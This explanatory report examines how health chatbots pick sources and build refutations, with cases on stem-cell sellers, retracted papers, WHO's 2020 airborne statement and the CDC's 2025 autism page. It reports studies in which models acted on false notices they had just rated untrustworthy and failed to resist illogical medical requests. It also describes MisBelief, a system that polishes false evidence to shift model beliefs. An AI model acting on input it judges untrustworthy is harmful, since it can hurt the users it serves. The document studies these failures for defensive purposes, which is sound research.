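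The third check should apply to the disputed claim as well as to the sentence that carries the link. Otherwise sentence 3 of the specimen, which is about the CDC, would pass with a link to the agency's vaccine safety page.

### Sellers as sources

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments, a subject on which many publishers have something to sell. Their questions included "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?", "Are stem cells good for autism?" and similar ones about cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries across London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and the chatbots supplied 5,025 links, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

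Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments to the public, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, news media 11.9% and community organisations 9.7%. The chatbots differed enormously in how often they linked to the sellers:

| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
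| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Three of the six chatbots rarely sent users to sellers, which shows that the practice is avoidable. These percentages count links, so they don't measure how often the chatbots repeated a clinic's claims.

About one in six of the for-profit links went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results. If they are right, a chatbot can cite a business as a source on a treatment the business doesn't provide.

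A financial stake makes some claims on a page more doubtful than others. A clinic that sells stem-cell treatment has a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so its page is poor evidence that the treatment works. If the clinic admits on the same page that the treatment is unproven, the admission is more believable, because it could drive customers away. Likewise, a vaccine maker's list of side effects deserves more trust than its assurance that they are mild.

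### Can a model judge credibility?

If language models could recognise credible pages, they could do much of this checking themselves. *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation* (Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada) tested this on web pages that people had already rated for a series of search-engine competitions about health misinformation. GPT-4o mini scored each page from 0 to 2 on how useful it was to someone deciding about a treatment, whether it supported the treatment, and how credible it was.

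With the best instructions, the model's agreement with the human ratings reached a kappa of 0.59 for usefulness and 0.50 for the page's stance on the treatment. For credibility, kappa never rose above 0.04 with any instructions the researchers tried. People also find credibility hard to judge, but human raters in an earlier study agreed with each other at a median kappa of 0.44. In one case, the model gave a high credibility mark to what seems to have been a sales page for an ankle brace, which the human raters had marked low.

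GPT-4o mini gave cautious marks for credibility on the whole, so it wasn't simply too trusting. Its marks were only about a third of a point away from the human ones on average, but a rater who gave nearly every page the same mark could achieve that without being able to tell good pages from bad ones. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they asked for a single mark covering a page's purpose, correctness, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. A sales page could do well on some of these and badly on others, so separate questions might work better. GPT-4o mini is also a small and fairly old model, and newer ones may do better.

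Recognising a bad source might not stop a chatbot from using it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules, asked them to rate each notice's credibility, and then asked them to act on it. Depending on the model, they went ahead in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. Rating the notice first did help somewhat, as harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average without that step. Making a payment is not the same as citing a web page, but chatbots may well cite sources they can identify as poor.

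### Retracted papers and invented diseases

A retracted paper is one that a journal has withdrawn, usually for serious errors or misconduct. It can still look like an ideal source, with a respected journal's name, qualified authors and hundreds of citations.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, including the ten most cited. For each article, the tools had to provide an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary, then say whether the article had been retracted and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, got all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 articles, while three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. The marking was strict, since an answer that called a retracted article "heavily criticized"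 counted as wrong. But the tools also included retracted articles in their topic overviews without warning, and SciSpace did so for 8 of the 15.

Models that work from memory do worse still. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 well-known retracted articles, and each labelled more than 80% of them as not retracted. But given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly labelled only 28 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted. Reading a paper more carefully may not help, because its abstract can stay the same after retraction. The remedy is to look up each paper's current status before citing it.

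Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. "Bixonimania" was supposedly a skin condition that turned the eyelids pink and was linked to blue light from screens. She made up a university and a lead author, mentioned the disease in blogs, and posted preprints about it, which are papers no journal has reviewed. In the preprints, she thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the whole study was made up.

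Chatbots began to suggest bixonimania to users who described the symptoms, though only after ruling out more common conditions. Microsoft's Copilot was writing about it in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Then a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and called bixonimania an emerging condition, which made the disease look even more credible.

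The preprints passed the first two checks because they were real documents and did describe bixonimania. Reading the methods section would have shown that they failed the third, and searching for the university would have shown that they failed the fourth. Counting sources would have made the claim look better supported than it was, because the blogs, the preprints and the journal article all traced back to one person. Peng and Feng say more generally that agreement between sources has value only if their evidence is independent.

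### Polished false evidence

Osmanovic Thunström left obvious clues that a serious forger would remove. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MisBelief, a system built to test the effect of false evidence without such clues. GPT-4.1 first writes a false claim based on a real news article, then plays three roles. The planner drafts evidence for the claim, such as an expert's statement or a leaked report. The reviewer flags anything that conflicts with well-known facts, and the refiner rewrites the evidence to remove the conflict. The reviewer and refiner repeat this over several rounds.

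The researchers then had other models rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On the subtlest false health claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.67 without evidence and 3.21 with the polished evidence. False evidence from an earlier method lowered its rating slightly, to 1.51, so the polish seems to matter a great deal. Across all models and subjects, belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93.0%.

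The scores are less alarming than that percentage. A rise from 1.67 to 3.21 takes GPT-5 from disbelief to roughly the middle of the scale. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the polished evidence credible, and a reader who can't look anything up *should* become less sure when shown apparently good evidence. But a chatbot that moves from "false" to "unsure" will no longer refute the claim, and its advice may change too. In 29% of cases, the evidence led models to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one.

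The most effective response that Wan and colleagues report resembles the fourth check. A separate model first infers what the writer of the evidence might be trying to achieve, then warns the model that will judge the claim. The warning consistently reduced the shift in belief, even though it contained no new facts about the claim.

### Ranking by publisher or by study quality

A chatbot that finds twenty pages on a claim has to choose which to rely on. It could rank them by type of publisher, with government agencies and universities at the top and sellers at the bottom. Agnoli and colleagues recommend something like this for Google, after finding that AI Overviews cited more commercial health sites and fewer government and academic ones than the ordinary search results did. The method is fast, needs little more than the web address, and would have removed most of the stem-cell clinics.

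There is little evidence so far that using authoritative sources makes replies more accurate. In the Google study, overviews scored better on accuracy and completeness if their sources did well on a version of the HONcode, which gives credit for a government or academic publisher. The correlation was only 0.10. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which general chatbots outperformed two tools that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, disputes the study's methods. The tools also differ from the chatbots in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sources.

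Ranking sources by publisher overrates some and underrates others. A university's press release about a study in mice ranks as high as its best clinical trial, and a retracted paper in a famous journal still ranks high. A manufacturer's page ranks low even if it correctly lists what is in a vaccine. The categories also overlap, because a teaching hospital is both an academic institution and a seller of treatments. Official bodies, too, are sometimes wrong or disagree with one another.

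Ranking sources by study quality deals with several of these problems. A systematic review of good trials ranks above a single trial, and a single trial above a report on a few patients, whoever published them. But this method depends on studies being reported honestly. A fraudulent trial that describes perfect randomisation may look excellent until the journal retracts it. The method is also slow, and it doesn't help with points that need no study, such as what the CDC recommends. Language models may not be able to apply it reliably, given that the 22 models Tayebi Arasteh tested graded evidence no better than chance.

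Knowing who published a study mainly helps in judging whether it took place as described. If it did, its quality determines what it proves. A chatbot should therefore use the publisher to screen out sources, then choose among the rest by the quality of their evidence on the question. For sentence 6 of the specimen, it would cite a current systematic review of flu-vaccine trials by people who don't sell the vaccine.

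## What if official health bodies are wrong or disagree?

A chatbot that screens sources by publisher will almost always accept the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Neither sells treatments, and both are right on most questions. But in March 2020 WHO made a false public statement about how COVID-19 spreads, and since November 2025 a CDC web page has cast doubt on one of the best-tested findings in vaccine research. A chatbot that relied on either body for these topics would have repeated its error.

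### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

WHO made its error in a refutation. WHO's *Fact Check* (2020) rejected the claim that COVID-19 is airborne on the grounds that the virus travels mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are "too heavy to hang in the air" and quickly fall. WHO said people could catch it within a metre of an infected person, or by touching a contaminated surface and then their face. WHO also issued the text as a graphic dated 28 March 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published a copy, *FACT CHECK*, in 2024.

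Even if the statement about droplets had been right, it would not have justified the heading, because a virus that spreads *mainly* in droplets may still spread partly through the air. WHO's scientific brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (29 March 2020) described the virus more carefully, as "primarily" transmitted through droplets and contact. WHO was also using technical terms. The brief defined droplets as particles more than 5 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre across, and those under 5 thousandths as "droplet nuclei". To specialists, "airborne" meant spread by these smaller particles, which float for longer and travel further. The public would more likely have taken the heading to mean that the air in a room was safe.

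Others disagreed with WHO at the time. The CDC recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients, and Donald Milton, who studies how viruses spread through the air, told NPR (2020) that the CDC "has it exactly right". He also suggested opening a window if somebody at home was ill, a precaution missing from WHO's graphic.

WHO replaced its brief on 9 July, citing updated evidence. Earlier that week, Milton and a colleague had urged health bodies to take airborne spread seriously, in a published appeal backed by more than 200 scientists. In the new brief, WHO accepted that people might catch the virus from the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By the end of 2021, WHO described airborne spread at both short and long range in its public advice.

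Meanwhile, journalists had repeated the fact check. The National's *Rumours that coronavirus is airborne are false, WHO advises* (2020) reported WHO's answer to a rumour that the virus could linger in the air for up to eight hours. There were good reasons to doubt the eight-hour figure, but the headline rejected airborne spread altogether. It would have been more accurate to call the figure unproven and say that whether the virus was airborne remained unsettled.

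### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC told parents that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). On 19 November 2025 the CDC revised its autism webpage to call "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had "not ruled out" a link with vaccines given in infancy. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, as Choi and Weixel (2025) reported in *CDC reverses its stance on vaccine autism link*.

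The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk. Axios (2025) reported that a note said the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after Kennedy promised that the CDC would not remove such statements. The page therefore contradicted itself, so a chatbot could have cited it for either verdict, and a program that checks whether sources support claims might have passed both.

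Allen (2025) writes in *What to Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism* that Kennedy ordered the change and that nobody consulted the CDC's own specialists. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation, a research charity, also said in a report carried by KRDO that no CDC scientist had vetted the text and that it came from administrators at Kennedy's department. A department spokesman told Axios that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

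Medical bodies rejected it within a day. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the conclusion that there is no link "clear and unambiguous", TribLive reported. A week later, a group of autism and disability organisations published a joint statement, AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), citing nearly three decades of research, including dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people, that had repeatedly found no causal link. Halladay noted that European countries, Canada and Mexico also stood by the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. WHO's vaccine-safety committee reaffirmed that position in December.

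Dismissing the evidence because studies have "not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism sets a standard that no study can meet. Researchers can compare very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and show that any effect would have to be tiny, but they cannot show that it is exactly zero. By that standard, "vaccines do not cause baldness" isn't evidence-based either. Goodman (2025) reported in *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* that Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, described the wording as a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines.

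In July 2026 Kennedy's department revised the page again while it was seeking Cassidy's support for a new CDC director. Owermohle, in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website*, quotes the new sentence: "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." This is true, but scientists can rule out one suspected cause without knowing the real ones. Cassidy called the edit a sign of good faith. The edit also removed the page's reference to him, according to NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump's CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents*.

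The main claims remained on the page, including the "not ruled out" statement (CIDRAP, *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*) and the statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*). The page also still cited a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys (NOTUS, *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*). The publisher had retracted the study in May, after a statistical reviewer found that the data did not support its conclusion.

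Many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some are writing their own guidance, according to Brown's (2026) *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*.

### A chatbot that uses only government sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving answers "only from official government sources". Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

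In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder, an infectious disease specialist who reports for CBS News, found that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that people would never again be dominated by officials who tell them to defer to experts. But the answers of a chatbot limited to government sources still depend on whoever controls the government's websites.

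We would expect a mixed result from this design, because most official health pages are sound. Even on autism, one scientist in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025) considered most of the CDC's other pages accurate. But if the chatbot retrieves and repeats a bad page, such as the CDC's on vaccines and autism, its answer will be faithful to an official source and still leave the user with a false belief.

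A chatbot's operators can also restrict what it discusses. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still debunked some of his other claims. The restriction concerned politics, but operators could limit health answers just as quickly.

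Chatbots with a wider choice of sources don't have to follow the CDC. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism, which contradicts the CDC's page, but it also gave the CDC's recommendation of two doses, at 12 to 15 months and at 4 to 6 years. Treating the two questions differently was reasonable, because the CDC is the best source on its own recommendations, whether or not they are wise. The centre put a short list of questions to one chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how often chatbots in general departed from the CDC after the change.

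### How a rubric would score each case

Suppose a researcher grades chatbot replies by comparing them with the relevant page from WHO or the CDC. The table shows how four replies would score against that page and against the evidence available when the chatbot wrote each reply.

| Reply | Marked against the official page | Marked against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020: "COVID-19 is not airborne." | Correct (WHO) | Too certain |
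| March 2020: "It seems to spread mainly in droplets, but airborne spread is possible." | Wrong (WHO) | Correct |
| December 2025: "Vaccines do not cause autism." | Wrong (CDC) | Correct |
| December 2025: "Studies have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism." | Correct (CDC) | Misleading |

The official standard gets all four backwards. It rewards too much certainty in the first case and too little in the second.

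Naming more than one body doesn't solve this. The CDC's precautions in March 2020 were closer to the truth than WHO's fact check, but WHO is right about autism and the CDC's page is wrong. A rubric that always preferred one of them would have failed in one of these cases. Adding the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives less protection than it seems to, because the NIH and the CDC are in the same government department and answer to the same secretary.

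A fixed store of official documents can also go out of date. A store filled in spring 2020 and never updated would still contain WHO's fact check, so a chatbot using it would go on denying airborne spread for years. Replacing each page with its latest version would fix this, but in November 2025 it would also have replaced a correct CDC page on autism with an incorrect one. Dating each verdict, as recommended earlier for claims still under study, at least lets the reader see which version the chatbot used. The researchers who maintain the store also need to check why a page changed before they accept the new version.

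### Should a chatbot defer to the official body?

The case for deferring to official health bodies is stronger than it looks from these two failures. They are famous because they are unusual, and we can't infer from them how often official bodies are wrong. Health agencies employ specialists who read far more of the research than any patient could. Language models have done poorly at grading evidence, so a chatbot that overruled WHO whenever it found a persuasive paper might make many more mistakes than it corrected. Deference is also easy to check, since anyone can compare a chatbot's reply with the official body's page.

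People have reason to trust a CDC page because they expect the CDC's scientists to have examined the evidence and reviewed the wording. The scientists had no such role in the 2025 change, so that reason did not apply to it. A checker would catch this by applying the source checks described earlier to the page as well as to the agency. The page exists and contains the disputed statement, but it relies on a retracted study, and political appointees with a known position decided what it would say.

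WHO's mistake is harder to reconcile with the view that chatbots should defer to health bodies. WHO had a scientific brief with references, but still published a heading that went beyond it. A chatbot that deferred only to pages with proper scientific review could easily have repeated "not airborne". It would have done better to use the word "primarily", as WHO's own brief did.

### Who decides what the consensus is?

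The main alternative is to follow the weight of evidence, or expert consensus as a guide to it. On vaccines and autism, this gives a clear answer. Many research teams in different countries have studied the question, and medical bodies that Kennedy doesn't oversee agree on what the studies found.

In March 2020, a careful reading of the evidence would not have given the right answer on whether COVID-19 was airborne, because the evidence was thin and the experts disagreed. Specialists in hospital infections and scientists who study how particles move through air could reach different conclusions from the same data, and counting health agencies would probably have favoured droplets. But a careful reading would have led to a verdict of "unsettled", which was accurate, rather than "false". The verdict could also have come with practical advice, such as opening a window, which is easy and was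 worth doing before anyone knew how much it helped.

Kennedy's department and its critics both use terms like "evidence-based", so those terms don't show who is right. Whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as the consensus, and should name the reviews and expert bodies they relied on, with dates. Agreement should count for more when it comes from groups that have examined the studies themselves and don't share a government or a funder. If there is no such agreement, "unsettled" should be the correct verdict in the rubric, and a confident answer in either direction should lose marks.

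This leaves the chatbot with less to decide, but it doesn't help with a new claim that no rubric covers. For such claims, deferring to the official health body is a sensible starting point, provided the chatbot looks for signs that the official page is out of date or conflicts with other bodies' advice.

### Reporting a disagreement without false balance

A chatbot could also report what each body says without choosing a side. This would have worked well in March 2020, when a reply could have told the reader that WHO considered droplets the main route of transmission, that the CDC advised airborne precautions for those caring for patients, and that nobody yet knew how much the virus spread through the air.

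The same approach could mislead readers about autism. "The CDC says a link has not been ruled out, while paediatricians say there is none" is true, but it makes the link sound like an open question. Chatbots make this kind of mistake. An audit in *BMJ Open* of 250 health answers from five chatbots found hedging that gave "false balance between scientific and non-scientific information", according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*.

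Leaving the CDC out altogether is risky too. Parents may find the page for themselves, and then wonder why the chatbot hid it. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* describes how, when official guidance changes, people online present the change as proof that the earlier statements were lies. A better reply would give the verdict first and then deal with the disagreement:

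> No, vaccines do not cause autism. Large studies in several countries have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no increase in autism. Since November 2025 a CDC web page has suggested that the question is still open. CDC scientists reportedly did not vet that change, and US medical bodies and health authorities abroad reject it.

The two cases differ in whether the disagreement comes from the evidence. Milton and WHO disagreed about how an unfamiliar virus behaved, which better data could settle and later did. The CDC's page applies a test that no amount of data could satisfy. A reply that presents the second kind of disagreement as if it were the first creates false balance, even if it quotes both sides accurately.

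### Showing how the conclusion was reached

FrameWorks Institute's *Making Trustworthy Health Information Land* (2026), a one-page guide to communicating about health, recommends that writers show "the process, not just the conclusion" and avoid language that amounts to "just trust us". It argues that people who can follow the logic don't have to rely on trust alone. The guide offers advice rather than experimental evidence, but the advice suits a time when readers disagree about which institutions deserve trust.

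However, giving reasons doesn't make them true. WHO's explanation in March 2020 was easy to follow. WHO said the virus couldn't hang in the air because heavy droplets fall. This was wrong because people also breathe out particles small enough to float. The "not ruled out" argument on the CDC's page is just as easy to follow, and may well convince a reader who doesn't know what studies can and cannot prove.

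Giving reasons lets other people find the mistake. An aerosol scientist could see which step in WHO's argument failed, which would have been impossible if WHO had only announced that its experts were sure. This works only if the chatbot supplies the evidence it says it will provide. When Ross's colleagues asked ChatGPT for key papers on the risks of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it promised to separate papers that documented real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it listed no papers.

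In the specimen reply, sentence 3 ("The CDC says the vaccine is safe") depends on the reader trusting the CDC, and it could become false if somebody edited the CDC's website. Sentence 2 gives the reason that the injected vaccine contains no live flu virus. That would remain true whatever the CDC published, and a reader who doesn't trust the CDC could check it in the product information from another country's regulator.

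## What makes the reasoning in a refutation sound?

In sentence 4 of the specimen reply, "Millions are vaccinated each year, so it cannot cause flu", the premise and the conclusion are both true, but the premise doesn't support the conclusion. Writing the argument out in full shows where it fails and how to repair it.

### Repairing sentence 4

The full version has to include any premise that the writer left unstated:

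1. Millions of people get the flu shot each year.
2. Nothing that millions of people do each year can give them flu. (unstated)
3. Therefore, the flu shot cannot give them flu.

Line 3 follows from the other two, but line 2 is false. Millions of people travel on crowded trains every winter, and some of them catch flu there.

The writer may have meant something better: if the shot caused flu, somebody would have noticed by now. But people usually have the shot in autumn, as flu and colds start to spread, so some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Only a comparison can separate coincidence from cause, so the argument needs one:

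1. If the shot caused flu, people would catch flu more often in the days after it than similar people do after a dummy injection.
2. Trials that compared the two groups found no such increase.
3. Therefore, the shot probably doesn't cause flu.

The number of people vaccinated no longer matters. "Cannot" has become "probably doesn't" because a trial could miss a very rare effect. Sentence 2 of the specimen, about the absence of live virus, does support "cannot". The simplest fix is to move the conclusion of sentence 4 to after sentence 2 and delete the rest of sentence 4.

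### Three tests of coherence

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) was an early attempt to define good explanations formally. Kotonya and Toni built PUBHEALTH, a collection of 11,832 health claims with journalists' explanations for their verdicts, and proposed three tests of coherence. The tests rely on whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is.

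The table applies the tests to explanations of a true claim, "The injected flu vaccine cannot give you flu", on the assumption that only live virus causes flu.

| Test | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | Every sentence entails the claim | "It contains no live virus. Pharmacies offer it every autumn." |
| Weak global coherence | No sentence contradicts the claim | "It contains no live virus. A few people do catch flu from it." |
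| Local coherence | No two sentences contradict each other | "It has no side effects. It often causes a sore arm." |

These definitions suit true claims, but a good refutation contradicts the claim, so it would fail both global tests. Kotonya and Toni addressed this by counting the relation as neutral when an explanation contradicted a claim labelled false, which lets a refutation pass the weak test but not the strong one. Comparing each sentence with the verdict instead of the claim would be simpler.

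With that change, the specimen reply passes the weak and local tests but fails the strong one, because sentences 3, 5 and 6 don't show that the shot cannot cause flu. Sentence 4 is the worst piece of reasoning in the reply, yet it passes all three tests because it states the conclusion and therefore entails it.

The three coherence tests are also hard to apply. Five people judged 25 of the journalists' explanations and passed 76.8% on strong global coherence, 98.4% on weak global coherence and 65.6% on local coherence. The last figure implies that about a third of the professional explanations contradicted themselves, which would be surprising, and the raters agreed with one another only modestly (kappas of 0.24 to 0.48). Programs that detect entailment passed fewer than 9% of the journalists' explanations on strong global coherence, probably because people fill in background knowledge that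 the programs lack.

Kotonya and Toni's system wrote explanations by summarising articles, and some were garbled. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which *Tell Me Why* (2024) evaluated on both verdicts and explanations for public-health claims. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models can be coherent but wrong. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it was in 2020.

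Newer tests also check the reply against its sources. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the notes that X users attach to misleading health posts. A note fails their correctness test if it exaggerates its sources or quotes them selectively, even if it is coherent.

### How false claims misuse real studies

Many false health claims cite a real study that doesn't support them. For *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) collected 184 such claims from articles by Health Feedback, a fact-checking group that works with scientists. They rebuilt each one as an argument with an accurate premise from the study, one or more unstated false steps, and the claim as its conclusion.

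One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The accurate premise is that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus in a 2005 laboratory study. To get from there to the claim, a reader has to accept three false steps:

- A drug that works on cells in a dish will work in people.
- Hydroxychloroquine will have the same effect as chloroquine.
- The virus that causes COVID-19 will respond like the one that caused SARS, which is the virus the researchers used.

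A reply that says only "This is false, hydroxychloroquine does not cure COVID-19" leaves the study unexplained. A reader who has seen the study still has what looks like a good reason to believe the claim. A better reply would accept the accurate premise and then attack the steps that follow it:

> The study is real, and chloroquine did protect monkey cells in a laboratory dish from a coronavirus. But many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients, and the study didn't test hydroxychloroquine or the virus that causes COVID-19. In later large trials, hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19.

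The last sentence is needed to justify the word "false". Glockner and colleagues note that a bad premise weakens this kind of conclusion but does not necessarily make it false. Without the trials in patients, the reply would show only that the claim was unproven.

The claims in *Missci* contain 2.4 false steps on average. If a claim needs all of its steps, refuting any one of them defeats the argument, but some are better to refute than others. A reply that said only that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine are different drugs might lead somebody to take chloroquine instead. The point about cells in a dish is better because it applies to both drugs.

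Sometimes a claim is false because it ignores part of the study it cites. Another claim in the collection is that the spike proteins produced after RNA vaccination can damage blood vessels. The cited study concluded that vaccination could *protect* blood vessels. The refutation has to report that conclusion, because readers couldn't detect the omission from the claim alone.

### Correcting the facts or exposing the technique

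*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) compares two ways to answer a false argument. A topic rebuttal gives the facts, such as a vaccine's safety record. A technique rebuttal explains the misleading technique the argument uses. Schmid and Betsch list five common techniques: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective use of evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic.

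In one script, a Mr Miller argues that nobody should have a vaccine unless it is 100% safe. The technique rebuttal identifies this as an impossible expectation, because no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100% safe. The "not ruled out" argument on the CDC's autism page uses the same technique.

The researchers ran six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants read or heard a science denier's message, followed by a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both or no reply. The researchers measured participants' attitudes and intentions before and after, and expressed the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

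| Rebuttal | Protection of attitudes | Protection of intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Extra benefit of using both | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the harm done by the denier, and neither was clearly better. The later experiments repeated the first with more varied participants, in the United States as well as Germany, and in writing as well as audio. The climate experiment was the exception because the denier did not measurably change people's intentions, so there was little harm for a rebuttal to reduce.

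Technique rebuttals have a practical advantage because they can be reused and still give a reason. An explanation of impossible expectations, for example, fits many claims. The thirteen standard texts of Malek and colleagues could answer many claims only by leaving out the reasons.

However, these experiments measured persuasion, not whether the reasoning was sound. Showing that Mr Miller's demand is unreasonable doesn't show that the vaccine is safe. A refutation of his conclusion still needs to include the vaccine's safety record, even if adding it persuades no more people.

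Later research has tested corrections more generally rather than repeating this comparison. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) found that a myths-versus-facts format reduced misconceptions about vaccines, and that no format increased them, either immediately or a week later. Researchers still dispute the average effect of corrections. In *Reply to*, a response to a critique by Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their earlier finding that attempts to debunk science misinformation do not succeed on average. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results but found that the effect became statistically significant under some other statistical methods.

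### Can models find the false step?

In the *Missci* tests, the researchers gave GPT-4 the claim, the accurate premise and the fact from the study that undermined it. GPT-4 had to write out the false step and name the fallacy. Its first choice of fallacy was correct for 32% of the steps, and it named at least one fallacy correctly for 57% of the claims.

The model was much better at describing a fallacy than at naming it. Human reviewers estimated that, with its best instructions, 87% of the false steps it wrote would fill the gap in the argument, but only 50% would do so and also have the right name. The names are ambiguous, and human annotators agreed on them only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The description matters more in a refutation, because a reader can understand "those were cells in a dish" without knowing the term "fallacy of composition".

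Real studies are harder to work with than prepared summaries. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), the same team replaced the summaries with passages from the studies. GPT-4 Turbo then found at least one false step in 44% to 50% of the claims, depending on its instructions, compared with 58% to 62% when it had the summaries.

The passages could also mislead the models. GPT-4 called 3.6% of the false claims true when it answered from memory, but 27.4% when it was given the relevant passages from the misused studies. A chatbot that looks up the study behind a claim may therefore become more likely to endorse the claim, even when the study is sound and the chatbot has found the right passages.

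Telling a model to look for fallacies can lead it to report them in true claims too. In preliminary tests, Glockner and colleagues found that models reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of a set of true ones. The researchers had asked which fallacy applied, not whether there was one, and the models nearly always named one.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. More recently, Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, improved models' ability to name fallacies by training them on extra examples of false steps invented by a language model. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 35 percentage points on the *Missci* test. But the models were given the false step and only had to name the fallacy, whereas a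 model writing a refutation must first find that step.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models did not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Testing only a model's knowledge would miss this failure.

### Falsehoods in doctors' notes and bad arguments

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how the wording around a medical falsehood affects whether models accept it. Their study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, using three kinds of text:

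- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that doctors had added
- 140 pieces of misinformation from online forums
- invented medical cases that doctors had checked

*Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts. It reports 300 invented cases.

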